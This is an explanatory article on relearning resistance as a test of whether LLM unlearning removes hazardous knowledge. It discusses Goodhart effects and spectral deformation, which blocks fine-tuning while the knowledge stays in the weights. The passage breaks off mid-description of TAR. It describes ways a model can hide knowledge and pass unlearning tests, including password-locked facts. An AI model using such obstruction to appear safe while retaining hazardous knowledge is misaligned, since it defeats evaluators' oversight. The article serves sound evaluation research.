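# Relearning resistance as a safety metric, and what happens when it is optimized

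## What is relearning resistance, and what is it taken to show?

Relearning resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore knowledge or behavior that a developer has trained a language model to lose. Researchers measure it in training steps, examples or computing time. It is the most commonly measured form of tamper resistance, which is a safeguard's ability to survive deliberate changes to a model's weights.

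Relearning resistance is mainly used to check unlearning methods, which aim to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. If the knowledge returns after a few training steps, it was probably never removed. Many papers take slow relearning as a sign that the method worked, but a model can relearn slowly for other reasons. Those reasons matter more once researchers start choosing or training models for slow relearning.

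### Fine-tuning, optimizers and unlearning

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the training text badly. The rule that turns the slope of the loss into weight changes is the optimizer. The simplest one is gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

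Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. AdamW, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of past slopes and gives each weight its own step size. Both optimizers use local information about the loss, so their speed depends on the shape of the loss around the current weights as well as on how far the weights have to move.

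Developers pretrain a model on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Unlearning is usually a kind of fine-tuning, and so is relearning, which trains the model on some data to bring back the lost material.

Most unlearning methods need two datasets, a forget set whose influence the developer wants to remove and a retain set on which performance should stay the same. A basic method called gradient difference minimizes $-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where each $L$ is the model's loss on that dataset. The first term worsens the model's predictions on the forget set, the second preserves its performance on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

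The usual yardstick for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, presented it as 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions sit close to dangerous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts of it, and guessing scores 25%. (The set that later papers use is smaller: *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives about 1,270 biology questions, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.)

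Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, which later papers call RMU. It disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text and keeps them near their original values on ordinary text. For biology, the hazardous text (the forget set) was a collection of research papers used to write the questions, and the ordinary text (the retain set) came from Wikipedia. In Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the method cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%.

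### Suppression, removal and obstruction

A model can score near 25% with its weights in quite different states. Suppose a model can answer that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a developer wants to remove this fact. After unlearning, the model no longer gives the year.

One possibility is *suppression*, where the weights still hold "1948" in an easily restored form. Unlearning has only broken the link between the question and the answer, and a little fine-tuning repairs it. Another is *removal*, where the weights no longer hold the year at all, and teaching it to the model again is about as hard as teaching it the first time.

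*Obstruction* means that the weights are arranged so that an optimizer makes slow or unstable progress on questions about founding dates during fine-tuning. The model may or may not still contain the year, so obstruction can coexist with either of the other two. The troublesome combination is a model that still contains "1948" but takes a very long time to produce it again under fine-tuning.

### Why researchers began to measure relearning

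Early evaluations looked mostly at outputs. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that such evaluations could establish little. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning held up well on those researchers' own measure of familiarity with the books, but the model still answered questions about Harry Potter and represented the material internally about as well as the original model did.

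RMU is a harder case because it passed several tests beyond plain questioning. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract the knowledge failed after 2,500 steps, though it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. But when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions came back. They stated that the method does not prevent relearning once the weights are public.

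In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of how a model's weights can retain knowledge that its outputs don't show. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable, which is the most an output-based test of unlearning could require. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster at every learning rate they tried.

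Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to produce suppression first. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The share of omitted rules in the models' output quickly fell from one half to almost zero. But the internal representation of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps, and the models could still use the rules to interpret a context. In their analysis, the time to suppress a behavior grows as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the time to lose the representation grows as $1/\eta^2$, so the gap between the two becomes very wide at small learning rates.

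*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes relearning tests as a frequently used check of robustness. But according to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that edit the weights still rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

### Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test

Relearning on the forget set has a confound because the training data contain the answers. A model that outputs "1948" after training on "1948" may have recovered the year or may just have learned it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that avoids this confound.

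They started from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could practically guess, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the World Health Organization dated from 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

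Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that are independent of each other, so that learning some gives no help in guessing the rest, and split them at random into a set $T$ and a set $V$. The developer unlearns all of them. The tester then fine-tunes the model on $T$ and asks about $V$. Fine-tuning on $T$ should undo any general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, but it cannot teach the facts in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ rises, the weights must have held those facts all along. The developer's task is to find

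$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

which is to say, the method that leaves the least to recover under the *best* attack. One fixed fine-tuning run gives only a lower bound on what the best attack could recover.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The four datasets were the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions split so that $T$ and $V$ never shared a subject, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and randomly generated birthdays of invented people. In each test, Deeb and Roger trained the model on 628 facts and measured its accuracy on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They unlearned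 the facts as plain text and retrained on them as multiple-choice questions, so a change of format alone could not explain a failure to recover. They tried several learning rates and kept the most successful.

The main measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Retraining could recover most of the forget-set accuracy even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

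Because guessing earns points, even a model that knows nothing has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 60% and guessing scores 25%, that rate is 42%. A rate of 88% then means that about four fifths of the accuracy above chance came back. The conclusion that these methods had mostly hidden the facts still holds after this correction.

Results differed for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but stayed high for RMU. A rate below 35% is close to that of a control model, which had never encountered the birthdays and reached 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger guess that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that evaluations that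 teach a model made-up facts and then unlearn them may overstate how well unlearning works.

They also built a model that hid particular birthdays while still answering about others. Such selective hiding might not be undone all at once, but accuracy on the hidden birthdays recovered from 35% to 83%. They did not present a failure to recover as proof of removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, for instance, training on $T$ might not restore $V$. The test also needs independent facts, so it does not extend easily to a skill such as programming, whose parts depend on each other.

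### Fast and slow relearning are not equally informative

One way to put the inference is in terms of odds. Observing slow relearning should multiply the odds that the knowledge is gone by

$$\frac{P(\text{slow} \mid \text{removed})}{P(\text{slow} \mid \text{retained})}$$

The numerator of this fraction, the probability of slow relearning if the knowledge was removed, is high because a model with nothing to recover has to learn from scratch. The denominator, the probability of slow relearning if the knowledge is still there, is harder to estimate. If retained knowledge nearly always comes back fast, the denominator is small and slow relearning is strong evidence of removal. But if something other than removal can slow the optimizer, the ratio moves toward one and slow relearning becomes weak evidence.

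Fast relearning is the stronger evidence, because it is hard to see how an optimizer could restore a large body of independent facts in a few steps unless the weights still held them. The strength of this evidence depends on how much there is to learn. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret string came back after a single gradient step, and concludes that the edit had not removed it. But gradient descent on the secret also teaches the secret, and one short string is not much to learn. A probe that still read the edited model perfectly is better support for that conclusion.

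A reader raised a deeper objection in a comment on Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the forum post that announced the held-out-facts test. The reader suggested that removing Harry Potter perfectly might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, which a small amount of related text would then fill. The reply was that such a hole offers little assurance, since a malicious user or a misaligned model might fill it too. That seems right for safety purposes, although it changes the claim from "the weights hold the facts" to "the weights make the facts easy to recover".

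Slow relearning has more possible explanations. The tester may have picked a poor learning rate. The model may have collapsed during the attempt, losing its general abilities and therefore failing the target questions too. Or the weights may obstruct the optimizer, which can happen even if the model's outputs are unchanged.

Deeb and Roger criticized relearning time as a measure for two reasons. It has no reliable baseline, so a given number of steps does not by itself show whether information was hidden or removed (later work compares against a reference model, one trained without the forget set). It also works poorly on methods designed to make fine-tuning slow. Their own test shares the second weakness, as Roger acknowledged in the comments on the forum post. If a model revealed hazardous facts only to someone with a password, and nobody could fine-tune it successfully, the test would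 indicate that the facts were not in the weights even though they were. In 2024 he considered this a remote worry, because the fine-tuning defenses he knew of failed when the attacker varied the method slightly.

### Diagnosis, acceptance and training

How strong a conclusion the odds ratio can support depends on how people use the measurement. In *diagnosis*, a researcher fine-tunes a finished model to find out what unlearning did. Nobody chose the model for its relearning curve, so there is little reason to expect its weights to contain an unusual obstacle to relearning. The work of Lynch and colleagues and of Deeb and Roger is mostly diagnostic.

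The measure becomes an *acceptance criterion* when people use its results to decide which method to publish, recommend or put to use. Lee and colleagues observe that recent studies treat resistance to relearning as the primary criterion for robust unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares methods by their accuracy after fine-tuning, and its ranking can change when the fine-tuning data come from a different domain. Choosing among candidates by this measure creates pressure to optimize it. A team that tries forty settings and keeps the one with the flattest relearning curve has, whether or not it meant to, selected for whatever flattens the curve.

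Optimization pressure on the metric is greatest when slow relearning is the *training objective*. Selection can only choose among existing models, while an optimizer with this objective can move every weight, at every step, toward any arrangement that scores well, including arrangements that no ordinary training run would reach. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes one such design with two levels of optimization. An inner step looks for the small change to the weights that would best restore the lost knowledge, as a relearning attacker would, and an outer step adjusts the model so that even this change restores little. TAR, a tamper-resistance method, likewise trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

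### Goodhart's law

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants of the effect, which they say occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the goal is to have removed the knowledge from the weights, and the proxy is the number of steps it takes for the knowledge to return.

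*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is $M = G + X$, the goal plus an error, then picking the highest $M$ also picks a high $X$. This applies to the acceptance criterion because the winner among many unlearning methods will tend to be one that got a lucky random seed or a badly tuned attack. Usually the winner's score overstates how well it does on the goal, but higher scores still go with better results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how the error is distributed. With normally distributed errors the effect stays weak, but if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers a higher proxy score can mean a worse result on the goal. There is some reason to worry about that here, because removal can make relearning only about as slow as first learning, while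 obstruction has no such limit. Removal therefore cannot explain the most extreme scores.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among models produced by ordinary unlearning methods, slower relearning may well go with less retained knowledge, but we can't infer that the same is true of models whose weights are far from any that ordinary training produces. Selection and direct training can both lead to such models, though direct training does so much sooner.

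*Causal* Goodhart, which requires an intervention, is the closest match for using slow relearning as a training objective. In the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone changes the metric directly without changing the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Training can similarly lengthen relearning time by making optimization harder without removing the facts from the model.

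*Adversarial* Goodhart fits only in part, because it needs an agent with different aims and an optimizer has no aims of its own. But a developer who gains from passing a relearning test does have aims, and could prefer an easy way to obstruct relearning to the harder task of removing the knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant's account of the "cobra effect" still applies (the name comes from a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them). In their model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved, and changes it. How readily a model responds to fine-tuning is such a cause. As long as it hardly varied between models, relearning time could serve as a rough gauge of retained knowledge.

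Under Roger's 2024 post, a reader suggested the held-out-facts test as a target for automated research and asked how much to worry about Goodharting, adding that work combining unlearning with training against relearning had more or less tried this already. Another commenter, who distrusted interpretability-based measures under optimization, put more faith in "SGD making loss go down when the knowledge is present" (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains on small batches of data). Obstruction is the case where the knowledge is present but the loss does not go down, or does not go down soon enough for the tester to notice.

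## Can relearning be slow when nothing has been removed?

Relearning can be slow even when nothing has been removed, because changing the shape of the loss can slow gradient descent without changing the distance to the solution. An example with two weights shows this. In 2026, researchers also changed the loss this way in an 8-billion-parameter language model by rewriting a few layers. The model's answers stayed the same, but ordinary fine-tuning wrecked it within about ten steps.

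### An example with two weights

Suppose relearning has to restore just two weights, $x$ and $y$, whose correct values are both zero. The loss is

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 x^2 + \lambda_2 y^2\right)$$

where $\lambda_1$ is larger than $\lambda_2$. These two numbers are the curvatures of the loss, the rates at which its slope changes in each direction. Their ratio, $\kappa = \lambda_1 / \lambda_2$, is the condition number. When it is large, the loss looks like a long valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes very gently toward the solution.

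One step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_1$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is greater than $2/\lambda_1$, each step carries $x$ past zero and leaves it farther from zero than before, so the error keeps growing. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both weights, although $y$ alone could use a much higher one.

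A safe choice is $\eta = 1/\lambda_1$. It corrects $x$ in one step and multiplies $y$ by $1 - 1/\kappa$ at every step, so cutting the error in $y$ a hundredfold takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1 - 1/\kappa)}$$

steps. With $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 10$, that is about 44 steps. With $\lambda_1 = 1{,}000$, it is about 4,603. The starting point and the solution are the same in both cases, so there is exactly as much to relearn, but relearning takes about a hundred times as long.

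Tuning the learning rate helps much less than changing the optimizer. The best fixed rate for this loss, $2/(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, reduces the counts to 23 and 2,303 steps, but the ratio between them barely changes. Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction, takes both weights to zero in a single step at either condition number. The figure of 4,603 steps therefore depends on the optimizer and the loss surface, and is a poor guide to how much there was to relearn.

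### Distance and shape

A language model's loss has billions of directions, but a similar rule holds if the loss is shaped like a bowl (strongly convex, in mathematical terms). *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ be the steepest and shallowest curvatures, and $L_*$ the lowest possible loss. With a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, one step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla L\|^2 / 2\lambda_{\max}$. In a bowl, the squared slope $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is at least $2\lambda_{\min}$ times the remaining gap $L_t - L_*$. Together these give

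$$L_{t+1} - L_* \le \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)(L_t - L_*)$$

so each step is sure to close at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the gap. At a large condition number, this guarantees very little.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the matching bound for the weights:

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2$$

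Here $\theta_*$ is the solution and $\theta_0$ is the starting point. Removal should increase the initial distance, $\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|$, while this kind of obstruction increases $\kappa$. A relearning test measures only $t$, which can increase in either case.

The condition number $\kappa$ affects the step count much more than the starting distance from the solution does, because the distance enters only through a logarithm. In the two-weight example with a condition number of 10, starting ten times farther from the solution raises the count from 44 steps to 66. Making the condition number ten times larger instead raises it to 459. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, weakens the effect of curvature but doesn't eliminate it. Even for Nesterov's method, the best of the methods that use only slopes, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of the steepest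 curvature.

These bounds assume a bowl-shaped loss, which a language model does not have. They are also only upper bounds on the remaining error, so an optimizer can do better. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that a large condition number is therefore necessary for slow convergence but not sufficient. In the two-weight example, for instance, gradient descent finishes in one step at any condition number if $y$ is already correct and only $x$ is off.

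They conclude that the slope on the unwanted data also has to be small, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Enlarging the condition number before fine-tuning reduced that rate only to 20.1%. Flattening the slope reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%.

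Zheng and colleagues also studied a simple setting in which learning can slow without any loss of information. A fixed matrix transforms the input data, and fine-tuning adjusts only the weights that turn the result into a prediction. If the matrix is invertible, every linear prediction that can be made from the raw data can also be made from the transformed data.

They trained such a matrix on house-sale records to make sale price hard to learn and lot area easy. The matrix raised the condition number for sale price to about 19 times its value on the raw data and lowered the one for lot area to about a twentieth of its value. Gradient descent then converged more slowly on sale price than it did on the raw data, even though it used the best possible step length every time, so a badly chosen learning rate can't explain the slowdown. No matrix can make one task harder and the other easier if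 the data for the two tasks vary most along the same directions.

### How spectral deformation works

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, brought the idea to language models with a method called spectral deformation, or SpecDef. It works on the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along particular directions. One can write any weight matrix as

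$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

where $V$ holds the input directions, $U$ holds the output directions, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of the singular values, largest first.

Singular values affect training because each layer's output passes through the layers after it. If a later layer stretches its input strongly, a tiny change to an earlier weight has a large effect on the output. Rosati and colleagues prove that the maximum curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by terms that depend on the neighboring parts of the network and on how well their directions line up. Unless those terms are close to zero, enlarging the singular value must eventually increase the maximum curvature. In three kinds of small network, they found that larger singular values led to higher curvature and more training steps.

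SpecDef first multiplies the $k$ largest singular values of $W$ by a number $\alpha$. This turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$ and the weight matrix into $\tilde W = U \tilde\Sigma V^\top$. On its own this would ruin the model, because signals along those directions would come out $\alpha$ times too strong. SpecDef therefore inserts a new layer directly after the altered one:

$$C = U \Sigma \tilde\Sigma^{-1} U^\top$$

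The new layer shrinks the same directions by $\alpha$ and leaves the others alone. Because $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix, the two layers together give

$$C\tilde W = U \Sigma \tilde\Sigma^{-1} U^\top U \tilde\Sigma V^\top = U \Sigma V^\top = W$$

SpecDef leaves the model's output unchanged for every input, apart from rounding errors. It uses no training and no forget set, so it could not single out biology, or any other subject, for removal. Altering ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

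The effect on training is easiest to see with single numbers instead of matrices. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and the layer inserted after it multiplies by 1. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the first number becomes 30,000 and the second becomes 0.0001, so an input of 1 still produces an output of 3. But for that input, any change to the second number is now multiplied by 30,000 in the output, instead of by 3. For a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to the second number rises from $3^2 = 9$ to $30{,}000^2$, or 900 million, so the highest stable learning rate for gradient descent falls by a factor of a hundred million.

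AdamW works better than gradient descent here, but still not well enough. It moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one step on the second number changes the output by 0.3, a tenth of its value. In the original model, the same step would have changed it by 0.00003. A real layer also has millions of weights, which all move at once. If the learning rate is low enough to keep the inserted layer stable, the rest of the model's weights hardly move. Rosati and colleagues describe the aim as forcing the optimizer down to a learning rate at which its updates have no effect.

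### Relearning tests on the deformed model

For their main test, Rosati and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already undergone unlearning of the WMDP biology material with an existing method, ELM. It scored 20.4%, slightly below chance. They applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers, enlarging 25 singular values in each. Then they fine-tuned the model with AdamW on 1,020 of the biology questions and tested it on 255 others. They tried five learning rates, the highest thirty times the lowest, and ran each one with three random seeds.

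Each run lasted at most 510 steps and ended early if accuracy passed 60% or the model collapsed. Collapse meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

Without SpecDef, the ELM model passed 60% after 26 to 120 steps on average, depending on the learning rate. The original Llama 3 8B, which had not been through unlearning, took 16 to 93 steps. Because the ELM model was not much slower than a model that still contained the knowledge, ELM had probably suppressed most of that knowledge without removing it.

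With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, every run collapsed at every learning rate, lasting 10 to 13 steps on average. Rosati and colleagues repeated the test on a model unlearned with gradient difference and on the original Llama 3 8B.

| Model before SpecDef | Average steps to pass 60% without SpecDef | Average steps to collapse with SpecDef |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with ELM | 26 to 120 | 10 to 13 |
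| Unlearned with gradient difference | 53 to 126 (at the lowest learning rate, 47% accuracy after 510 steps) | 10 |
| Never unlearned | 16 to 93 | 10 to 16 |

The last row matters most because the original model could answer about half of the questions before any fine-tuning, so it clearly held the knowledge, yet SpecDef made it about as resistant to fine-tuning as the two unlearned models. Earlier unlearning did make some difference at a smaller multiplier of 1,000, where all the runs on the gradient-difference model collapsed but some runs on the other two models survived at the lowest learning rate. At 10,000, this difference had almost disappeared.

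SpecDef barely affected ordinary performance. Rosati and colleagues tried multipliers as high as one billion, and scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks moved by at most one percentage point. The WMDP score moved by at most 0.1, as expected of a method that leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

They also compared the SpecDef model with ten earlier methods for unlearning or for resisting fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, fine-tuning brought all ten above 60% within about 130 steps on average. The SpecDef model did not exceed 60% at any learning rate. It computed the same function as the ELM model, which relearned within 120 steps, but a tester who ranked these models by resistance to relearning would put the SpecDef model first and might conclude that it had forgotten the most.

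Rosati and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, when they did the harmful fine-tuning with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Without SpecDef, the share of harmful answers passed 60% after roughly 190 to 580 steps. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, every run had collapsed by step 10.

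### The knowledge is still in the weights

SpecDef removes nothing by Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. Since $C$ and $\tilde W$ multiply to give the original matrix, the new weights contain exactly as much information about any fact as the old ones. If the deformation is strong enough, relearning fails whether or not the model has the knowledge, so the odds ratio for slow relearning is close to one.

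The Llama model, however, collapsed rather than relearning slowly. Rosati and colleagues count a collapse as successful resistance because an attacker wants a working model, but that reasoning may not apply to a test of *unlearning*.

One of Rosati and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closer to slow learning in the ordinary sense. They trained a three-layer network to tell apart points on two intertwined spirals, and searched for the best learning rate with and without SpecDef. For Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, SpecDef lowered the best rate from 0.01 to 0.0000001. After the same amount of training, accuracy was 65% with SpecDef and 81% without it, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The network was learning the task for the first time rather than relearning it, but the result shows that SpecDef can hold back training even at a well-chosen learning rate. The curvature-aware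 optimizers they tried on language models also failed to get around high multipliers, even though Newton's method needs only one step in the two-weight example.

Rosati and colleagues present SpecDef as a way to control the convergence rate, not to erase knowledge. They see its main use as preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally undoing a model's safety training. They also prove that determined attackers can restore fast training if they accept a larger model. SpecDef hinders training on all data, including harmless data, which they list as a limitation.

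It is also a deliberate construction, so it proves that this kind of obstruction is possible but not that it is common. Rosati and colleagues found that models produced by earlier methods had singular values close to those of the original model, even though those methods had slowed relearning at low learning rates. They think the most likely explanation is that the loss on the forget data had become unusually flat in some directions, which would also be a form of obstruction.

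## What does training produce when slow relearning is the objective?

Training language models to relearn slowly seems to produce mostly obstruction, usually combined with suppression. The evidence for removal is stronger in some experiments on image classifiers. Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef by hand, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent would find similar obstacles on its own. Most of the methods below help address that question because they reward slow relearning without specifying how to achieve it.

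### Relearning convergence delay

The most direct attempt is *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, in which Khoa Tran and Simon Woo define a score for slow relearning and design an unlearning method to raise it. The score is an area under the relearning curve:

$$\text{RCD}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_u, D_f) = \int_0^{\infty} \left[\Phi(\mathcal{T}(\theta_u, D_f, t), D_f) - \Phi(\theta_f, D_f)\right] dt$$

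$\theta_u$ are the unlearned model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set, and $\Phi$ is the model's error on the forget set. Training the unlearned model on the forget set for time $t$ with algorithm $\mathcal{T}$ gives the weights $\mathcal{T}(\theta_u, D_f, t)$, and $\theta_f$ are the weights that best fit the forget set. A model that relearns immediately scores close to zero.

The subscript $\mathcal{T}$ matters because, as in the two-weight example, the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. Tran and Woo work out their theory for gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, where the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/\kappa}$. Integrating that curve gives

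$$0 \le \text{RCD}_{GD} \le \kappa \left(L(\theta_u) - L(\theta_f)\right)$$

The upper bound is the condition number times the loss gap, which is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set minus the lowest possible loss. The last column below shows how long relearning would take if it went as slowly as the exponential curve allows.

| Condition number | Loss gap | Upper bound on the delay | Steps until the gap is 0.1 |
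|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 53 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 300 |

The loss gap and the condition number count equally toward the bound, although the condition number does much more to prolong relearning. Neither measures information. A developer can raise the loss gap by making the model confidently wrong about the forget set, and can raise the condition number by reshaping the loss. Removing the knowledge would also raise the loss gap, but the bound would be no higher than if confident errors had produced the same gap.

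Tran and Woo turn the two factors into an update rule:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{rand}} - \eta\nabla L_{\text{retain}} + c\,\eta\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

The first two terms shrink every weight slightly (weight decay) and mix in a little random noise, $\theta_{\text{rand}}$, drawn from the distribution used to initialize a new network. The last two terms are ordinary training on the retain set and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and whose strength is set by $c$. The decay and noise are meant to raise the condition number. Tran and Woo assume that training steadily lowers it, so moving the weights back toward a random start should raise it again.

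The noise is weak because $\alpha$ is 0.9999 or 0.99999 in the experiments and the algorithm draws new noise at every step, so most of the draws cancel out. Their combined spread never exceeds 1% of the spread of the weights in a newly initialized network. In practice this part of the method is nearly all weight decay, which could cause real removal through a different mechanism from the one in the theory. Decay slowly erases everything in the weights, and training on the retain set rebuilds only what is needed for the retained data.

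### Results against a retrained model

For image classifiers, Tran and Woo could make the ideal comparison, with a model trained from scratch without the forget set. In one experiment, they had models unlearn a random half of TinyImageNet, a collection of small labeled photographs. The retrained model still classified 42.9% of the forgotten images correctly, because it could generalize from the rest. The variant with decay and noise scored 48.3%, and a model only fine-tuned on the retain set scored 59.5%. On the retained images, the decay-and-noise variant scored 90.0%, somewhat below the retrained model's 95.0%.

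The delay score is the sum of a model's error after each of 100 passes of fine-tuning on the forgotten images, so it can be at most 100. In one comparison, the retrained model scored 44.91. Random labeling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, scored 30.82, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone scored 4.32. The retrained model had the longest delay in nearly every setting, and the decay-and-noise variants also scored high. The delay moved toward that of the retrained model, which had nothing to recover, and generally stopped short of it. This is the best evidence of removal that any of these methods offers, because an obstacle in the weights could have pushed the delay well past that of the retrained model.

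That evidence is weakened by the choice of relearning data, which were the forgotten images themselves. This introduces the confound that Deeb and Roger's test avoids. Tran and Woo's membership-inference test, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data, also weakens the evidence. For a vision transformer in the same half-forgotten setting, the retrained model scored 0.891, random labeling scored 0.899, and Tran and Woo's three variants scored 0.950 to 0.953. By this measure, the variants resembled the retrained model less than random labeling did, although random labeling is a much simpler method.

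Damage to the model can also lengthen the relearning delay. SalUn, an existing method that edits only selected weights, had a fairly long delay in the tests with randomly chosen images, but its accuracy on the retained half of TinyImageNet was just 56.3%.

Tran and Woo got different results when they tried to make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, stop producing nudity. Gradient descent alone can't train this model, so they used Adam for relearning. They made three variants of each of two existing unlearning methods: one added gradient ascent, one added decay and noise, and one added all three. Every variant relearned about 1% to 5% faster than the method it was based on, and for both methods the variant with all three additions relearned fastest. Before relearning, some of these variants had seemed better unlearned than the originals. For instance, adding decay and noise to one method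 cut the share of test images containing nudity from 41% to 22%.

This does not isolate the effect of Adam, because the model and task also changed, and the differences are small. Still, the method was meant to lengthen the delay but shortened it under Adam. Tran and Woo list this as a limitation and call for methods designed to resist Adam. Relearning tests on language models normally use optimizers from the Adam family.

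### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, a method that runs the relearning during training and adjusts the model according to the outcome, rather than using a formula for relearning speed. Researchers have since re-evaluated and largely superseded TAR, but the paper documents the effects of this kind of training unusually well.

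TAR starts with a conventional safeguard, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. The main phase then minimizes

$$\lambda_{TR}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

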